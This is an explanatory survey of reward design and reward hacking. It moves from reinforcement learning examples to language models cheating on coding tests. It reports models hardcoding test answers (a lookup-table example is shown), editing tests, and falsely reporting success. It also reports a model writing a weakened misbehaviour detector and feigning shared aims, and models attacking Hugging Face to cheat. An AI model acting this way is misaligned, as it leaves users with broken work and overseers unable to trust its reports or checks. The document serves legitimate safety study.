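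The coefficient helped people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners compared pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking came from the true objective, so the coefficient contained information about the right answer that a real designer would have to get from a person.

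Writing a reward function is harder than choosing between existing ones. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a craft between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of landings, which landing an expert preferred in each pair, and how many points their own weights gave each landing. Six of them also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient for their weights. People adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. Agents trained on the first group's rewards touched down on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five people's. The spread of the second group's results is consistent with one person's reward succeeding nearly every time and the other four almost never, in which case one more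 successful reward would have narrowed the gap considerably.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method for tasks where even collecting examples of behaviour is slow or dangerous. One language model plays a stakeholder, and another interviews it until they have a short list of measurable features. For a pandemic, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The method then makes up pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown versus more under looser rules, and sets the features' weights from someone's choices between them.

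The researchers tested this on the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues used, and compared it with asking a language model to write the reward directly. For a glucose reward that puts health first, the directly written rewards had an average coefficient of 0.16 when the model had no description of the objective, 0.27 with a realistic description and 0.21 with an extremely detailed one. The new method scored about 0.85 with either description. It did worse than direct writing on one of the traffic rewards, where it scored close to zero with the realistic description. In these tests, the choices between outcomes came from a language model or from the known reward. Nobody has yet shown that people can make these choices reliably, especially when some of the outcomes are impossible.

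Language models can also run the whole cycle of writing a reward, training an agent and revising the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such systems on simulated robots and tested 30 of their design choices, only four of which clearly helped. The cycle still needs a way to judge the trained agent, and the benchmark's own scores did this poorly. Of 67 policies trained to control a humanoid, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the available score, but two raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as well. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

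### Poor method, or a task nobody can fully state?

Hungry Thirsty is good evidence that designers lack a systematic method. Everyone knew the objective, and it could be specified exactly with four numbers, yet more than half of the experts still got it wrong. The parked-car check takes a few lines of arithmetic, but most of the published rewards failed it. Better procedures should prevent many such mistakes.

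*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing what to reward. The designer lists the objectives and keeps asking why each one matters, so "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds something measurable for each underlying objective, removes duplicates and sets the weights from choices between hypothetical outcomes. Shi and Knox have not tested the procedure on designers, and finding something measurable can still mean using a proxy. In their own example, they use peak acceleration or jerk as a proxy for collisions. On that measure, a car that rolled slowly into a child might score better than one that braked hard to avoid the child.

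Driving also shows why some tasks are hard to specify completely. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress as the share of the route a car has covered. Under that definition, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. How bad it is to be left halfway depends on where the passenger was going and why, which the car may not know. Passenger comfort, legal penalties and fuel are also measured in different units. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money, as the US Department of Transportation did in 2020 when it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. That would give designers a principled way to set weights, but they would still have to list everything that matters. Some objectives may be impossible to express as a reward function. Subramani, Williams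 and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that formal ways of stating objectives differ in which tasks they can express.

The experiments favour the first explanation partly because researchers can only count wrong rewards in a task with a known right answer, where any mistake must come from the designer. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would not readily apply to tasks whose true objective is hard to specify. The Lunar Lander study likewise assumed that its eight features were enough to describe a good landing.

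The robot ratings give a rough idea of what happens when there is no known answer. The two raters, who both co-wrote the benchmark paper, largely agreed on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but agreed less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). A better procedure can help a designer write down a judgement that people share, such as preferring a parked car to a crashed one. Where people disagree about what counts as good behaviour, someone has to decide whose judgement the reward should follow before anyone can check whether the reward is right.

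## Can a flawed reward be repaired or replaced?

Better procedures for writing rewards reduce mistakes but don't eliminate them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train safely on a reward that is probably wrong, and for ways to train without a hand-written reward.

### Reading the reward as evidence

A robot that takes its reward literally treats every number in it as deliberate. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the robot should instead treat the formula as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer wrote the reward with some training environment in mind, and presumably liked the behaviour it produced there. The inference rests on one assumption:

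P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose every step costs a robot 1 point, and the designer can either subtract 2 more points for each square of grass or ignore grass. In training, the first reward sends the robot along 8 squares of dirt. The second sends it along 6 squares, 4 of them grass. The designer picks the first. The training area has no other terrain, but the robot will later meet a new kind. With β at 1 and three equally likely true rewards, the inference runs as follows:

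| Possible true reward | Value of the dirt path | Value of the grass path | Chance of picking the first reward | Probability given that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 2, new terrain costs 10 | −8 | −14 | 99.8% | 47% |
| Grass costs 2, new terrain earns 10 | −8 | −14 | 99.8% | 47% |
| Neither terrain matters | −8 | −6 | 12% | 6% |

The robot can now infer with fair confidence that grass is bad, but it has no evidence about the new terrain. On average the new terrain is worth 0, so a robot that maximised the average reward would cross it as if it were dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan for the worst of the likely rewards. If the direct route has 6 squares, two of them new terrain, its worst possible score is −26. A detour of 10 dirt squares scores −10 in every case, so the robot takes the detour.

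The new terrain in the tests was lava, which covered 5 per cent of the test maps and none of the training maps. The robot entered lava less often than one that maximised the reward as written, even when it had no lava detector and saw each square as 50 noisy numbers. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

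The researchers point out that the same caution would keep the robot away from a pot of gold. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe, and that the designer's written reward produces good behaviour in the training environment. If a training map had contained lava and the written reward had sent the robot through it, the robot would have taken this as evidence that lava was acceptable. The researchers tested the method with simulated designers.

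Two follow-ups collect more evidence from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer chooses between reward functions, and the method selects the comparisons that should reveal most about the goal. This did substantially better than the original method in new environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method looks for a true reward that explains them all.

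### Penalising known shortcuts

A designer who has seen the robot misbehave can simply penalise what it did. Osei tried this on the cleaning robot that hid dirt under a rug. The robot incurred a cost of 1 for each patch it covered, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. In that small world, every episode satisfies

rise in sensor score = patches delivered + cost

The cost therefore equals the gap between the proxy and the true objective. If the designer could cap the cost at K, deliveries would fall short of the rise in the sensor score by at most K.

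Osei tested a penalty of 2 points per unit of cost, but not a cap. The trained robot never used the rug. It delivered two of the four patches and was holding a third when time ran out. But this robot also had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the robot slid back towards delivering nothing, so the penalty was evidently not enough by itself.

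The equation holds only because the cost covers every way to raise the sensor score without cleaning. If the robot could also push dirt off the edge of the grid, the score would rise with no delivery and no cost. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

### Staying near known behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues prefer a penalty that isn't tied to any particular shortcut. They judge reward hacking against a baseline they call the base policy, and define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount.

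This definition leads to a guarantee. If we measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of how often the new policy visits each situation to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

Suppose the base policy spends 10 per cent of its time in unusual traffic situations and the new policy spends 50 per cent there, with the mix of situations within the unusual and ordinary groups unchanged. Then χ² is about 1.78. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.9, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.58 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain. If the base policy had spent only 0.1 per cent of its time in unusual situations, the proxy would have to rise by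 6.9 standard deviations. Human drivers hardly ever enter the situation of the cars that stopped on the slip road, so a χ² penalty would have strongly discouraged that behaviour.

Developers of language models already penalise departures from a base policy, but they usually compare the probabilities of actions rather than states. Over many steps, a small change in actions can lead to very different states. Suppose a robot working beside a stairwell has a 0.1 per cent chance of stepping over the edge at each step under the base policy, and a 1 per cent chance under the new one. After 200 steps, the chance that it has fallen is 18 per cent under the base policy and 87 per cent under the new one. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time had nearly the same actions as the base policy but left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and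 colleagues proved that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a gain in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states, because the reply doesn't lead to further states.

The next table shows the true reward with each of the two χ² penalties. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

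| Setting | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

All six penalised policies avoided the disasters caused by training on the proxy alone. The penalty on states and actions closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and the best available result in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task. The pandemic proxy omits political cost, and even a strong penalty cannot add the missing term.

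These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't do. The penalty would also discourage a good discovery such as AlphaGo's move 37, which human players hardly ever make.

### Preparing for the worst, or trusting less

Liu and colleagues consider every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst case works out as

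true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the traffic example, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation guarantees a true gain of 0.47 under the earlier formula and 0.52 under this one. This modest improvement depends on the same correlation. The researchers know of no principled way to choose r. They tried several values for each task and settled on 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose.

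Their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and earned similar true rewards. The first result is unsurprising, because they trained the policies to maximise worst-case return. A more practical finding is that the original method gave too little training to the network that estimates how often each policy visits each situation, and the resulting policies still entered some situations that the base policy never visited. Training the network for longer made the original method safer too.

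A designer can also reduce the reward wherever it seems unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and collects several ratings of each reward. It reduces the reward where the networks or the raters disagree. In grid worlds with three simulated raters, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent.

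The method assumes that disagreement increases with the size of the error in the reward, but many of the failures in earlier sections don't fit this assumption. For example, with the socks under the sofa, anyone who looked at the camera's picture would agree that the floor was clear.

### From objectives to weights

Shi and Knox prefer to get the reward formula right at the start. The designer finds a measurable quantity for each objective, and algorithms then do most of the remaining work.

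To choose what to reward, the designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which, and rates how hard each outcome is to measure. An outcome needs no term in the reward if the chosen terms already account for all its causes. An algorithm finds the set of terms that accounts for every outcome with the least measurement effort. The result depends heavily on the graph. If the graph listed speed as the only cause of journey time, the algorithm could use speed alone, the same proxy that left cars waiting on the slip road.

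The weights come from answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes. Suppose a taxi's reward depends only on time and money, and the passenger values a minute at between $0 and $1. The first question might be whether they would pay $10 to save 20 minutes. A yes means a minute is worth at least 50 cents, and a no means at most 50 cents. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers narrow it to less than a cent. When the reward depends on more than two things, each answer cuts away part of a many-sided region of possible weights.

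Shi and Knox see an advantage in the fact that the answers can never contradict one another, since each question covers only what the earlier answers left open. But this also hides mistakes. If a passenger who values a minute at 30 cents accepts the first offer by mistake, the procedure will estimate their value at 50 cents or more, however carefully they answer the other six questions. The procedure also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum.

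### Letting people judge the behaviour

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on a learned reward model. People compared pairs of short clips, and a network learned to give higher rewards to the behaviour they preferred. In the usual version of this method, the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

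so a clip with a reward 1 point higher should win about 73 per cent of comparisons. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

Learning the reward from human preferences meant that nobody had to choose weights, but the reward then depended on what people could see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The faulty reward for the Lego brick had measured the height of the wrong face, while here people had judged the grasp from a single camera angle. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

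A learned reward can also fail when nobody has been fooled, because the network only approximates people's judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this with a large reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements, and the researchers then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The large model's score for the chosen answer followed the curve

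d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised policy is to give an answer than the original policy. Taking the best of n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the large model's score peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400. At 60,000 answers it has fallen to about 1.16, while the smaller model's score is still rising. The researchers fitted the curve on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted their results at 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both raised the score. Optimising a larger language model did not make the peak come earlier. In their reinforcement learning runs, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

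Later work found the same pattern in other methods and began to explain how it depends on data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning version of the curve also fitted the results from these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

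Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data can take a policy. In their model, the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. With 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM), the data limit the gain to about 3.9σ. A million raise that limit only to 5.4σ. A designer who allows more divergence than the data support gets no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

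In the model, each answer's reward is unrelated to the others, so comparisons give no information about answers outside the data. Real reward models do generalise, but the predicted shape still fitted the experiments closely. The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge.

### Asking a language model for the reward

Some systems automate trial-and-error reward design by having a language model write the reward function. Eureka (2023) ranks its candidate rewards by a measure of success that a person supplies, so a flaw in that measure passes into the chosen reward. Eureka and a similar system, Text2Reward, are also designed for a fixed goal, so feedback can refine the reward but can't change that goal.

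A language model can also take the place of the human judge. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of messages from NetHack, such as "The door opens," and fitted a reward model to its choices. The reward for a message shrank each time it reappeared in an episode, so the agent gained less by repeating one event. An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

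The researchers then combined this reward with a hand-written one. The agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon, and the hand-written rule gave it 50 points when the Oracle appeared next to it. The agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time (Dharna and colleagues give 40 per cent). No earlier agent had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

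The agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Monsters then looked like other characters. The agent avoided attacking them and waited until one looked like the Oracle. The software checked only what the nearby character looked like, so it marked the task complete.

The flaw was in the written rule, but an agent trained on that rule alone never found the trick. The agent that found it had learned to survive and explore from the language model's reward, and it needed those skills to get that far. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". When they reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without really changing its meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. They also tried a version of the task where success didn't count during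 hallucinations, and the agent still did well, though it succeeded less often.

Sometimes the flaw is in the language model that acts as judge. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle needed. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began to add comments claiming skills the code didn't use. The second model copied these claims into its labels, so the collection looked far more varied than it was.

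### What the designer has to know already

Each repair needs information that the faulty reward doesn't contain. The house-cleaning robot that hides clutter shows how much these requirements differ.

| Repair | What the designer has to know | It prevents hiding if… |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | That the behaviour in training was good | the robot had nowhere to hide things in training |
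| Penalties for shortcuts | Every shortcut the robot could take | the designer thought of hiding |
| Staying near a base policy | A tolerable policy, and how well the proxy tracks the goal under it | the base policy rarely hides things |
| Discounting uncertain rewards | That disagreement reveals errors | raters or networks disagree about hidden clutter |
| Objectives, then weights | The objectives, how to measure them and what causes what | someone lists "people can find their things" |
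| Learned reward model | People who can judge the behaviour from what they see | the camera shows the inside of the cupboards |
| Reward from a language model | How to check the result independently | the model's evidence includes where things went |

Staying near a base policy requires the least foresight, because the designer doesn't have to anticipate exploits such as hiding mess in cupboards. However, the base policy must already clean acceptably. Recordings of people tidying might provide such a policy for housework, but the designer has no equivalent starting point for a task that nobody has yet done well.

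## Do written scoring rules still cause trouble in training language models?

Learned reward models let developers train a language model without writing a score by hand. For mathematics and programming, developers have gone back to written scores because a short program can check the answer, a method they call reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as optimising a model against checkers that evaluate the outcome. A checker might compare the final number in a solution with the known answer. For code, it usually runs unit tests, which give the program inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for tasks such as software development.

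A confident tone might sway a human judge, but it can't change a unit test's result. However, a test suite covers only the cases somebody wrote down, so it is a hand-written proxy for working code.

### One training step

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the nth prime number. The test suite checks that the 1st prime is 2, the 5th is 11 and the 10th is 29. In a simple version of the method, one training step goes like this:

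1. The model writes eight programs for the task, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The training software runs the tests and gives each program 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.
3. It subtracts the average reward of the eight from each program's reward.
4. It adjusts the model so that programs with a positive result become more likely and programs with a negative result become less likely.

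If two programs pass, the average is 0.25, so those two get 0.75 each and the other six get −0.25. One of the two might calculate primes properly. The other might be this:

```
def nth_prime(n):
    answers = {1: 2, 5: 11, 10: 29}
    return answers.get(n, 0)
```

This program looks up the three tested cases and returns 0 for everything else, so it gives the 6th prime as 0 instead of 13. It still gets full marks, and the training step reinforces it as strongly as the program that works. Adding a test for the 6th prime would catch this version, but not one that also stores that answer. Keeping some tests hidden from the model would help more.

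Training reinforces shortcuts most on hard tasks. Suppose 1 per cent of the model's attempts are lookup tables, which always pass, and the rest are real attempts. If the real attempts pass 95 per cent of the time, the average reward is about 0.95, and a lookup table scores 0.05 above it. If they pass 5 per cent of the time, the average is about 0.06, and a lookup table scores 0.94 above it, so training reinforces each lookup table about 19 times as strongly.

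### What METR found in 2025

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on two collections of software and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 exploited the scoring or the set-up in 0.7 per cent of runs on the first collection, HCAST. On the second, RE-Bench, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task o3 eventually did it in every run. In one case o3 was asked to write a fast program and wrote one that returned the correct answer the scoring software had already calculated.

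The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may explain much of the difference. METR adds that the tasks may have been harder and that the software connecting the model to its tools was different. The counts are probably too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and had another model read the HCAST transcripts. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, the methods found five cases in total but agreed on only two.

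Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results for one task, which METR ran 20 times with each prompt. The model cheated in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, and just as often when asked not to cheat. The rate was 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods the designer would have intended, and 70 per cent when it said the work would help Alzheimer's researchers. With so few runs, differences of this size could be chance.

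People who tried METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who exploited a task the way the models did. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

METR's staff had to read transcripts and judge each case. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) counts cheating automatically. It changes the tests in existing coding tasks so that they conflict with the written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises primes while a test requires it to reject 7. The model is instructed to follow the description over the tests, so any program that passes must have broken the instructions, and the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

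In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the suite contains tests for both the right answer and a wrong one on the same input, so no ordinary program can pass them all. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involves repairing large pieces of real software, but only 2.9 per cent of those based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also wrote code that recognised the test inputs or made every comparison come out equal.

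Zhong and colleagues had already chosen the wording that most discouraged cheating. The next table shows how much that wording mattered on the conflicting tasks, and what happened when models could stop and report a faulty task.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
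| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and report | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and report | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Conflicting instructions don't explain the high cheating rates. The loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all the tests. Models couldn't do both, so a model that passed had at least obeyed half of the request. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the instructions didn't mention passing.

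The strictest wording forbade cheating and also told the model to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests, which gave it another acceptable way to finish. METR's prompts gave o3 no such alternative, which may be why those prompts had so little effect. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised the test inputs. Read-only access would also have protected GenProg's answer files.

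These rates describe what models do when honest success is impossible, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same models cheat on ordinary work.

### How many tests can a model beat?

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined whether the tests could be exploited rather than whether models were inclined to exploit them. They took 1,860 command-line tasks for AI agents from five public benchmarks and told models to look for ways to pass the checks without doing the job. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second round on the tasks most likely to be exploitable, they confirmed 331 as exploitable, or about 18 per cent.

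The models were told to cheat, so the result doesn't measure how often they would do so unprompted. It does show how many published tests would give full marks for cheating if a developer used them as training rewards. The true share may be higher, since better attempts might succeed on tasks where these failed. About 62 per cent of the successful exploits were programs that passed every test but contained no real logic, like the table of primes. The faults were specific to individual tasks, so no single repair to the testing software would remove them all.

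Hidden tests may not be enough to catch such programs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a language model that judged the code, and a check for edited test files. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. One difficulty is that an honest program with a bug can also fail a hidden test.

### Written rubrics

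Unit tests cannot determine whether a research report is good, so developers can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, and have a second language model grade the report. Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for citing a source. If the grader checks only that a source is present, an irrelevant source earns the same 2 points as a good one.

A rubric is a weighted sum of features, like Dellacherie's formula for Tetris, except that the judge applying it can also score a feature wrongly. METR expects rubrics to lead to something like test exploitation, with models learning to convince the judge that an answer is good.

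The closest documented case involves a reward model, and nobody seems to have intended the result. Rogero recounts that OpenAI built the reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but it scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of the output to train further models, which learned to do the same.

Goblins are easy to notice, but it would be much harder to measure how much a model games a rubric for research reports, because there is no known right answer to check the reports against.

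### Rates in 2026

Recent tests have found very different rates of cheating. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, from May 2026, tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. But Rogero notes that some models that did not cheat on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

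Developers also publish their own figures in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5 per cent, or 20 per cent with a prompt against cheating. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45 per cent without the prompt and 37.5 per cent with it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the prompt (31.6 per cent) than without it (24 per cent).

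*CheatBench* (2026) gives agents tasks that are hard to do honestly and makes a shortcut available. According to a Ukrainian news report, 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, the shortcut was a file containing the answer, and nobody explicitly told the models to leave it alone. Grok 4.6 tried to cheat in 81.5 per cent of cases. OpenAI's Astra had the lowest rate, at 48.2 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 per cent of the game tasks and in all of the tasks involving difficult reports and knowledge questions.

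The newest figures, from the security company Gray Swan, are far lower for some developers. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, and 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. For the same test, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

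The two Astra figures, 48.2 and 0.8 per cent, are not directly comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer model, but the tests also offered different opportunities to cheat. A model that would never tamper with the scoring code may still use an answer file that nobody has declared off limits. The *CheatBench* paper warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities the test's designers had planned. The differences between models' scores in Gray Swan's test are more informative, since every model faced the same scenarios. They suggest that developers can do a great deal to reduce the problem, though the test can't show which of their methods worked.

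Small rates still matter for an agent that works all day. If it meets 100 such opportunities and has a 0.8 per cent chance of taking each one, the chance that it takes at least one is about 55 per cent.

Some of the evidence of cheating comes from settings that were not designed to catch it. Rogero cites the coding company Cursor, which had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at an ordinary programming benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out, so the score overstated its ability. Transluce examined real coding sessions for false reports of success and weakened checks, and rated nearly 2 per cent of the sessions in one collection as severe. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests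 they had been set.

### What else the model learns

A model that learns to exploit its tests may also learn to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic published a study of this in November 2025. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the study's design. Anthropic told a model about possible exploits, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked.

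The model learned to use them. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment. Further training on human feedback improved the model's behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

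Anthropic then changed the prompts used during training. Telling the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable sharply reduced the other bad behaviour, while strictly forbidding it increased that behaviour. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for a forbidden exploit also learns that breaking rules is rewarded, while a model with permission is only doing what it was told. Anthropic calls giving this permission inoculation prompting and says that it already uses the technique. It doesn't repair the tests, which still give full marks to programs that don't work.

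Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models from two families. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. With the invented documents instead of this prompt, the two Olmo models learned to use the exploits, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The most affected model in the documents experiment, a small Olmo model, misbehaved in 12.8 per cent of cases on average across six tests. More than four fifths of that average came from one test, which checked whether the model would frame a colleague and in which it misbehaved 65 per cent of the time. A larger Olmo model ended up clearly worse behaved than a copy trained the same way with the exploits disabled. But the largest GPT-OSS model became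 better behaved in a version of the experiment that combined the documents with the prompts.

The replication also found that the invented documents made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning, a result Anthropic had not seen. The researchers tried six prompts on one model, ranging from forbidding exploits to inviting them. The model learned to exploit the tests under all six, and the effect on its other behaviour was less clear than in Anthropic's study.

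A related experiment, *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, found that training models on examples of fairly harmless reward hacking made them more likely to reward hack when doing so required serious harm. According to its summary, however, the models may have realised they were being tested.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection to inoculation in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained models on examples of bad behaviour with a prompt that presented the behaviour as acceptable. The models then did well on the usual test questions, but the bad behaviour came back when a new prompt resembled the one from training, even if the new prompt said the opposite.

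Mixing the bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer as code. A developer whose tests let through a few exploits among many legitimate solutions could get a model that looks fine in conversation but misbehaves when it writes code.

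These experiments used supervised training on fixed examples, while Anthropic used reinforcement learning. When Dubiński and colleagues moved closer to Anthropic's conditions by using the model's own answers or including its reasoning, the effect shrank but did not disappear. They still think inoculation may be worth using, as long as developers don't treat a clean result on standard questions as proof that it worked.

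### Does the model know what the task was for?

The table of primes, like GenProg's empty list, passes because the tests left something out. But the programs GenProg evolved contained no information about what sorting is for. METR makes the same point about the boat in CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of races and so could not have detected that it was failing at one.

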